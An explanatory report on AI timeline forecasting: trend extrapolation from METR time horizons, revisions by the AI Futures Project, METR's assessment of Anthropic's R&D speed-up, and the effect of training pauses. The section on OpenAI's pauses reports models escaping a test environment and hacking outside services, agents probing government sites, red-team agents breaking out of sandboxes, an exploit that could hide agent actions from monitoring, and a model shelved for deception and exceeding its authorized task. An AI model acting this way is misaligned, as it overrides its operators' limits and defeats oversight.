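Forecasters who extend the same trend can disagree by years about when it will reach a milestone. For example, a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, is 7.4 doublings above the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The table shows how the date of reaching it depends on the doubling time, with the one-month threshold from earlier for comparison.

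| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 207 days | April 2028 | April 2030 |

The dates for the working month are 15 months apart, and the dates for the working year are 29 months apart. Any error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings still to come, so a ten-day error moves the working-year date by 74 days.

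### The data behind the line

All three doubling times come from METR. The 89-day figure uses models released since 2024, the 131-day figure uses models released since 2023, and the 207-day figure is the original seven-month trend, which starts in 2019. A short window picks up a recent acceleration sooner but contains fewer models, so choosing a window means deciding whether the latest change will last. METR's first report suggested that the doubling time might have dropped to three to five months in 2024, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported that estimate. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer grow as quickly.

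Revisions to the measure also move the date, by weeks or by months. METR's modeling fix of March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings, which delays the projected date of a working-year horizon by about six weeks at 131 days per doubling. Because the fix affected recent models more than early ones, it also flattens the trend slightly, which could add another five weeks. The larger task suite cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which brings that date forward by eight months.

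The starting value is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the projected date is November 2027 if the trend starts at 66 hours and March 2029 if it starts at 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so models may have passed through that range unusually quickly. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, which puts the easy range inside the 131-day window. But the easy range can't explain the speed since then. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon doubled every 97 days, even though difficulty over that span rises almost in line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they don't use release dates to estimate the horizons. They do note that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks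 and relied on an expert's estimate of how long each would take.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of window. Redwood Research estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. The estimate's author had expected a factor of four. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which take 19 months at METR's 131-day doubling time, so a forecast of "AI that can do a year of software work" could shift by that much depending on which software tasks it covers.

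### How fast errors grow

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond calculated how errors in technology forecasts should grow in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. At each step the logarithm changes by a constant average amount plus a random shock, and later steps don't undo the shock. If a forecaster estimates the average from m past steps and predicts τ steps ahead, the expected squared error is roughly

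σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of a typical shock. The first term adds up the shocks still to come. The second comes from misjudging the average step. The forecaster repeats that mistake at every step, so its contribution grows with the square of the distance.

With m = 6, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is 1.08σ at one step. It is 3.2 times as large at six steps (3.46σ) and 5.6 times as large at twelve. The two terms are equal when the forecaster looks as far ahead as her data go back, and beyond that the term for the misjudged average is larger. Farmer and Lafond tested a version of the model with correlated shocks on past data for 53 technologies and found that it described the errors well.

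For the time horizon, suppose each step is half a year, the data cover three years and a typical shock is half a doubling (an invented figure). The working-year forecast then has a typical error of 1.6 doublings, or about seven months either way. That is much less than the 29 months in the table because Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes that the true average rate never changes. Forecasters who choose different windows disagree about whether it does.

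### Curves that fit the same past

The projected date depends even more on the shape of the curve. Suppose the first doubling after February 2026 takes 131 days. If every later doubling takes the same time, the time horizon reaches a working year in September 2028. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the date is January 2028, and if each takes 10% more, it is October 2029. The accelerating curve reaches an infinite time horizon in September 2029, a month before the slowing curve reaches one working year.

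A year of data would hardly distinguish these curves. After 393 days, the steady curve has risen by 3 doublings, the accelerating one by 3.4 and the slowing one by 2.8, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 alone has a standard deviation of nearly one doubling.

Epoch AI tested eight curves in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a specific date. It fitted each curve to early data, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

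Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the fourth, WeirdML, showed none. Across those three, the most accurate fit used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. But on any one measure, several curves that bend upward did about as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate. It also tested the curves only six months ahead, so one that did well could still be useless for forecasting 2029.

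Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued for a curve that levels off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's 15 record-setting models up to November 2025 and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The S-shaped curve's squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential's. But they measured the error in units of time rather than in doublings, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominated the result. METR fits its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

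Later models are strong evidence against the simple S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. With that point in spring 2025, when the best models had horizons of about two hours, the ceiling would be near four hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, four days before the date on the preprint. METR's switch to a larger task suite is unlikely to account for a threefold gap.

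Ge and colleagues' broader argument holds up better against this. They also model progress as the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, and prove that a product of many such curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep starting. If progress works this way, extending METR's trend means predicting that breakthroughs will keep arriving fast enough to sustain it. The reasoning curve in their model is steepest in June 2026, so its slowdown would appear only in data from after that date. They say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

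In *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025), the blogger titotal raised the opposite problem, that a projected date can barely depend on the measurements. Part of the forecast behind *AI 2027* used an accelerating curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. On such a curve, raising the threshold in the example above from one working year to 167 would delay the date by only about eleven months, because the later doublings take almost no time. titotal also objected that the curve matched METR's earlier data poorly.

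The AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticisms and corrected its model, but the model still allows for an accelerating curve. Like Kwa and colleagues, the group argues in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that the time horizon must eventually become infinite. That is a good reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the forecast date depends on both.

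### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has documented its changes of mind at least as well as any other group. The table gives median dates from Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for the full automation of coding, except in the last row, which is for a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

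| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027–2028 (project's model) | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | A new model of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

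The largest move to a later date came in December 2025, when the project's model gave a date three to five years later than before. The model moved mainly because its authors had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding, and new data had little to do with the change. Lifland then added a year and a half to his model's output for unknown errors and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that full coding automation was less than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model.

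The April revision did follow new data. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought full coding automation would require, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The record 80% horizon was then 1.5 hours, 12 doublings short of three working years. With steady exponential growth, the faster doubling time brings the date forward by 18 months and the lower threshold by another six, for a total of two years. His median moved by only about a year and a half, probably because his model already included some acceleration.

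By August the project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they let uplift minus 1 grow exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling every five months, and 20 when coding is fully automated:

5 months × log2((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months

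That gives May 2028. Raising the final uplift to 32, the figure in the project's full model, adds less than four months. But if present uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers about the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030. The new method largely replaces uncertainty about the threshold with uncertainty about the starting value.

Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the methods share a model and differ only in how they set the effective compute needed to automate coding. Their own ranges were still very wide. Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles were June 2027 and October 2070, and Kokotajlo's were January 2027 and April 2030.

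The November revision came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning an AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. According to Mowshowitz, Lifland's median for a SAR had been about 2030.

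Their methods still disagreed by more than a year. The full model, using only simulations that matched METR's findings, gave February 2027. Extending self-reported gains in researchers' productivity gave mid-2028. A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, gave July or September 2027. The authors wrote the post in a hurry and warned that it might contain modeling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

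All of these forecasts leave out deliberate intervention. The August update clarified that its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible, and the November update assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. So changing views about the chance of a pause shouldn't account for any of the movement.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The November revision rests largely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI showed a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025. Based on all the evidence, METR thought the true speed-up was about twofold but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

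Projected dates vary widely across that range. A milestone four years away at the old pace would be 3.1 years away at 1.3 times that pace, 2.1 years at 1.9 times and 1.3 years at 3 times. Any further acceleration would shorten these times more.

METR's estimate also depends on which models it includes. According to Infobae, Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 shortly before, and METR's figure is higher because it added unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods of analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

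The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, using a different method. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually produce a one-time jump. Allowing for that jump lowers the growth rate, as Luisa Rodriguez explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Other measures of Mythos are mixed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd notes that outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's public index, while the AI Futures Project treats it as above the long-term trend on Anthropic's version of the index.

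How surprising the report is depends on this choice. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From that, Lifland and colleagues derived a speed-up from AI alone of 1.7, which is about 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. The same 80% applied to Ord's figure gives only about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. He says the report proved him seriously wrong, but on Ord's reading he was nearly right.

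The best reply to Ord comes from Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, who points out that the benchmark scores were only the public part of METR's case. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give competitors a roadmap. Outsiders who prefer 1.9 to 1.4 are therefore largely trusting METR's judgment.

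How far to extend the acceleration depends on what caused it. METR ruled out faster growth in compute, but more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, and METR thought non-AI causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If much of the acceleration came from a one-time increase in some input, the faster rate should fade as that input levels off, but if better AI produces better research tools, which produce better AI, the rate should rise further. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work.

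METR also warned that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to grade, may exaggerate overall progress. It added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration.

Small differences in an estimate can decide whether a forecast milestone has already happened. Anthropic plans extra security and monitoring for when AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". METR repeated the calculation with Anthropic's private data and got 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold.

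The AI Futures Project treats the report as evidence that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Its August grading found that general progress was slower than in the scenario. Both can be true because the grading averages many quantities, while the November comparison uses only how much AI speeds up research.

### Dates from crowds and surveys

Larger groups have changed their dates just as much. In a 2025 review of expert forecasts for 80,000 Hours, Todd noted that the average Metaculus estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) had dropped from 50 years to five years over a four-year period. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project cited an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and the betting site Manifold that put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%.

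Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts revised their answers later, and by less. The 2016 survey implied a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by about 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Respondents to the same surveys also estimated when machines would be able to do every human occupation. The date fell from 2164 to 2116 between 2022 and 2023, but it was still 69 years later than the date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two answers can hardly both be right. The gap between them is about five times as large as the change in the every-task date over a year of remarkable progress, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Metaculus forecasters answer a fixed question and can update their forecasts at any time, so changes in those forecasts are easier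 to interpret, although the median can also move because different people join.

Individual forecasters' dates have moved a long way in both directions. In 1988, Hans Moravec, a roboticist who compared computers' speed with the brain's, predicted human-level AI by 2010. By 1999 he had changed the date to 2040. Tom Davidson's economic model of AI development gave 2040 when he built it, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

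Long-range forecasts of other subjects give little reason to expect much better of AI forecasts. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster for border changes as forecasts looked further ahead. The researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, so AI is probably harder to forecast.

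### When a revision is justified

A forecaster can change her projected date without having made a mistake. If she uses evidence well, she can't know in advance which way new evidence will move her forecast, because if she knew, she should have moved it already. Her probability today is therefore the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

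A sound probability equals the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later, which limits how often large revisions should happen. In December 2025, Lifland's 10th percentile for full coding automation was mid-2027 and his median was mid-2032, which implies about a 12% chance before 2028. His November forecast of a SAR in 2027 implies a chance above 50%, because coding automation arrives first in his model. If his earlier probabilities were sound, the chance of such a rise was at most 12/50, or 24%, so the rise is weak evidence of overconfidence.

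The project's model looks worse on the speed-up. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. Lifland's version gave a range decades wide for the final date, but the model's range for an intermediate quantity only three months away was apparently too narrow. But the 4% applies to the true speed-up, and METR's estimate of it has a wide error range. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.3 times, the model did much better than its developers now think.

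Mowshowitz argues that many forecasters were correcting an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that their research was accelerating, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. If METR mostly confirmed public information, the large revisions in November were overdue. A company preparing to sell shares benefits from claims of rapid progress, so forecasters had some reason to wait for an outside check, but they should still have moved partway in September and the rest of the way in November. Mowshowitz also thinks some people have now gone too far, and puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

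Another test is whether successive revisions go in the same direction. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians both moved earlier in April, August and November 2026. If each move were equally likely to go either way, three in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time, so this only hints at slow updating. The longer history is evidence against a simple bias toward late dates, because both medians had moved later in December 2025. That move now looks like the worst mistake, since it rested on lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research, and METR reported such a speedup a year later.

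Forecasts that move to later dates need a different standard. If a forecaster gives an event the same small chance every year, her median date is always the same number of years away, so it moves a year later each year even if she has made no mistake. A delay is suspicious only when it is longer than the passage of time and the evidence can explain. Checking this requires her earlier probabilities for each year, but most published forecasts give only a median.

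## How much have deliberate interventions changed the pace so far?

Deliberate interventions had barely changed the pace of AI progress by early December 2026. While forecasters were moving their dates earlier, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, for about 25 days in all, and canceled one release. Anthropic also paused part of its training. On a trend that doubles every four months, OpenAI's pauses could have set progress back by about a fifth of a doubling, which is too little to see in METR's data. A year-long halt could set it back by three doublings.

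### What an intervention touches

A decision to slow AI can apply to training, a company's internal use of its models, public release, or the supply of chips.

Stopping a training run lowers the compute line immediately if that run would have set the record. The ECI and the time horizon fall behind later, when the resulting model would have come out. Restricting internal use slows work on future models because a company's own researchers lose access to AI agents. It doesn't make current models less capable, so no public trend line shows the effect for months.

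Holding back a release lowers the capability shown in the public record without changing the company's internal capability. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, note that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. A two-month lag is half a doubling when the doubling time is four months, and would be a full doubling if that time fell to two months. A ban on releases could stall the public ECI while estimates that include unreleased models, such as METR's for Anthropic, kept rising.

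Limits on chips take the longest to work because developers keep the chips they already own, but the limits eventually affect training, experiments and internal use together.

### OpenAI's training pauses

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the first pause followed on 20 July, when OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let workloads resume one by one.

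OpenAI described these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The hold therefore lasted at most 39 days, counting from the July shutdown. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

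OpenAI separately delayed GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, and it slowed development until the right safeguards were ready. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The release began in early September.

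The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI announced a wider halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that the company would not resume until it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

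OpenAI restarted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed, and reached the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access for this training. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

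OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. Anyone who dated the pause by the two announcements would have thought it lasted 28 days instead of 11.

Anthropic's position changed during August. The company first said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed in a post on its alignment and security work that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Models practice in these simulated settings, so the pause covered part of Anthropic's training.

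### The release that OpenAI canceled

On 28 September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorized task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Wall Street Journal called the decision one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could slow the industry, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

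The slowdown was short. OpenAI still released smaller GPT-6.1 models, including Terra, which Willison (2026) noted on his blog in late October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the missed October date and less than four months after the July shutdown. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

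Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had already passed GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 57 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, before OpenAI's new models came out. On the same index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The absence of GPT-6.1 Astra would have lowered a trend line that counts the best model from any company only if that model had been better than these rivals. It seems unlikely that it would have stayed ahead for long, since even its successor scored below Claude Fable 5.2.

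### The most a pause can cost

Suppose progress stops completely for a time L and then continues at its old rate. From then on, the time horizon is always where it would have been L earlier. If D is the doubling time,

H with pause = H without pause × 2^(−L/D)

and the loss is L/D doublings. Every later milestone arrives L late, whatever the doubling time. The table uses a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days.

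| | Length | Maximum loss in doublings | Maximum reduction in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.09 | 6% |
| OpenAI's summer pause | 14 days | 0.11 | 8% |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest planned run | Up to 39 days | 0.32 | 20% |
| No GPT-6.1 Astra in October (released models only) | 17–47 days | 0.14–0.39 | 9–23% |
| A halt of one year | 365 days | 3 | 88% |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. The last row shows an eightfold reduction. On the ECI, which has recently risen by 14 points a year, a two-week delay lowers the score by about half a point and a one-year delay lowers it by 14. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of nearly one doubling, eight or nine times the effect of a two-week pause, so nobody could find such a pause in the time-horizon data even if they knew when it happened.

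The actual delay was probably shorter, because much of the work continued. OpenAI kept running smaller-scale training and evaluations during the summer, and wrote in its September report that the pause "did not halt all research". OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes slowing the most advanced training runs to accelerate work on safeguards. Better safeguards can make later training possible, so some of the lost time may be recovered. Chip deliveries and data-center construction also continue during a training pause, so the next run can be larger.

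However, L/D leaves out other slowdowns that continue after the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running of models) it monitors. On a fixed compute budget, the company could run about 17% less of that inference. That is a loss of 0.26 doublings of available compute, or about six weeks of growth at the 5x yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates for training compute. This is longer than the two pauses combined, but it applies only to monitored work, and OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot. The company also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security changes.

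A lasting rule that lowered the growth rate by 10% would reduce growth by 0.3 doublings each year. So a mild permanent restriction can easily reduce total growth more than a complete two-week stop.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress suggests that a faster trend can easily hide a pause. METR found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast over the past year as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had stopped completely for four weeks of that year, its pace for the rest of the year would have been about 2.1 times the old one, which is also well inside the interval. Anthropic stopped only some of its training, so the actual difference would be smaller.

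### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls have lasted far longer than any pause, but they are very unlikely to have lowered the trend line for the world's largest training runs, because American companies have done those runs. The controls may have raised it slightly by leaving more chips for American buyers.

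The effect of chip export controls should show up in Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the training compute of the top Chinese language models had grown about 3x a year since late 2021, compared with 5x a year for leading models elsewhere. Over three years, that difference adds up to 2.2 doublings. The controls may have prolonged the slower growth, but they can't have started it, because it began about a year before them. Chinese companies could also use chips they had bought earlier and weaker versions that remained legal for a time. There is so little later evidence that the AI Futures Project left the leading Chinese company's compute out of its August grading.

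The controls have therefore had no clear effect on the trend lines that forecasters usually extend. They may still have affected the competitor they targeted, but those lines wouldn't show it because they track the leader.

### Is past policy already in the trend?

A forecaster might argue that a fitted trend already reflects policy, because models released since 2023 came out under export controls and new European rules, and after whatever safety testing their developers chose to do. Extending the trend would then carry the effects of these interventions forward.

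This argument works well when restraint stays roughly constant. If every company had paused for two weeks each year since 2023, the fitted slope would already be about 4% lower, and forecasters wouldn't need to subtract the next pause. But METR's 131-day doubling time comes from data published in January 2026, before any of the pauses described here. Adding the 2026 data wouldn't help much with a larger intervention, because a trend that includes 25 paused days at one company is weak evidence of what a year's halt at all of them would do.

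The economist Robert Lucas gave the general reason in a 1976 article on economic policy. A statistical relation fitted under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Lucas applied it to the relation between inflation and unemployment, among others. If a government raised inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and companies would come to expect the higher inflation, and the old relation would no longer hold.

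A cap on training compute would raise the same difficulty. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that freezing compute would roughly halve capability growth, but their data come from years when developers could keep buying more compute. Under a cap, companies would have a much stronger reason to look for efficient algorithms, just as OpenAI moved toward post-training when it became the cheaper way to improve a model. Growth might then fall by less than half, or by more than half if companies had too few chips for experiments.

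We can't tell from the critique which way a relation will fail, or by how much. This hardly matters for a two-week pause, because companies have no time to reorganize and L/D gives a sound upper limit. In a year-long pause, they would have time to change their methods, move work abroad or train in secret, and the line was fitted to data that doesn't show how they would do it.

### Signs of larger interventions

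More than 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies have signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's official accounts endorsed the letter, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that "we may have to pace" AI development. The letter calls for the ability to slow down but does not say when to use it, so it is weaker evidence of a coming slowdown than its title suggests.

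Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for "an extra year or two". If the time horizon doubles every four months, a delay of that length would mean three to six fewer doublings, leaving the horizon at 1/8 to 1/64 of what it would be without the delay. The delay would also be 15 to 29 times as long as OpenAI's pauses combined.

The AI Futures Project has proposed specific rules, including one that would let companies use an AI system for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months ago. At four months per doubling, researchers' tools would be 2.25 doublings behind the best models. The rule would slow progress only to the extent that better tools speed up research, a disputed quantity that the project's timelines also depend on. Readers commenting on the project's post also pointed out that it is hard to define when training ends, and that capabilities would build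 up without the feedback on alignment that comes from real use.

Mowshowitz reports that in late November OpenAI published how its models' pretraining perplexity had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed the figure as a way to measure the pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word fragment a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Unlike a benchmark score, perplexity doesn't reach a ceiling of 100%, but values are comparable only on the same text, divided into fragments in the same way. Pretraining perplexity also misses gains from post-training, which produced the reasoning models, so a company could hold it steady while its models kept getting more capable.

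People disagree about whether the US government could impose such rules quickly. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down. One reader objected that no existing statute mentions training runs or caps on capability, and that passing a law and writing the rules under it would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days.

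The US government has influenced releases without a new law. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to delay new models for security reasons, according to reports collected in OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* describes how OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. This supports the view that an administration can act fast if it wants to. But officials can see whether a company has complied with limits on a release because releases are public, while they would need inspectors or technical checks to enforce a limit on training.

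President Trump has shown little interest in going further. In September he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Anthropic has also become less likely to pause alone. In February it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

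Further short pauses seem more likely than one long halt. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, and its first two pauses began two months apart. If every leading company paused for 12 days every two months, they would lose at most 0.6 of the three doublings expected in a year, or about a fifth.

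## How can a no-intervention forecast be scored once someone intervenes?

Under the simplest rule, a no-intervention forecast is not scored once someone intervenes, because it applies only if nobody does. Prediction markets treat conditional bets the same way and refund them when the condition fails, as Astral Codex Ten explains. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2028 without intervention, and a treaty halts large training runs in 2027, her forecast counts as neither right nor wrong.

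A conditional forecast can be scored only if people can tell whether its condition held. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 dates assume development "as fast as is technically feasible", and there is no agreed test for that. Taken literally, the condition failed in the month of publication, because OpenAI spent most of August holding back its largest planned training run. A looser reading rules out only a large slowdown, but nobody has specified how large. The project's November wording excludes a "substantial" slowdown, also without specifying a size.

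A vague condition also lets a forecaster excuse any miss by pointing to some intervention. Suppose she gives 90% to each of ten milestones and six arrive on time. Her average Brier score is 0.33, which is poor. If she blames interventions for three of the four misses and counts all the hits, she has six hits out of seven and her score improves to 0.12. To prevent this, the rule must also void forecasts of milestones that arrive on time despite an intervention.

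The length of an intervention limits how much of a forecast's error it can explain. If a forecaster expected a milestone by the end of December 2026 and it arrives in June 2027, OpenAI's two pauses, totaling about 25 days, explain less than a month of the delay. This limit doesn't apply to restrictions that continue after a pause, such as extra monitoring.

### A condition that someone can check

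A checkable condition states in advance who would have to act, what they would have to do, on what scale and for how long, and who will decide whether it happened. An invented example:

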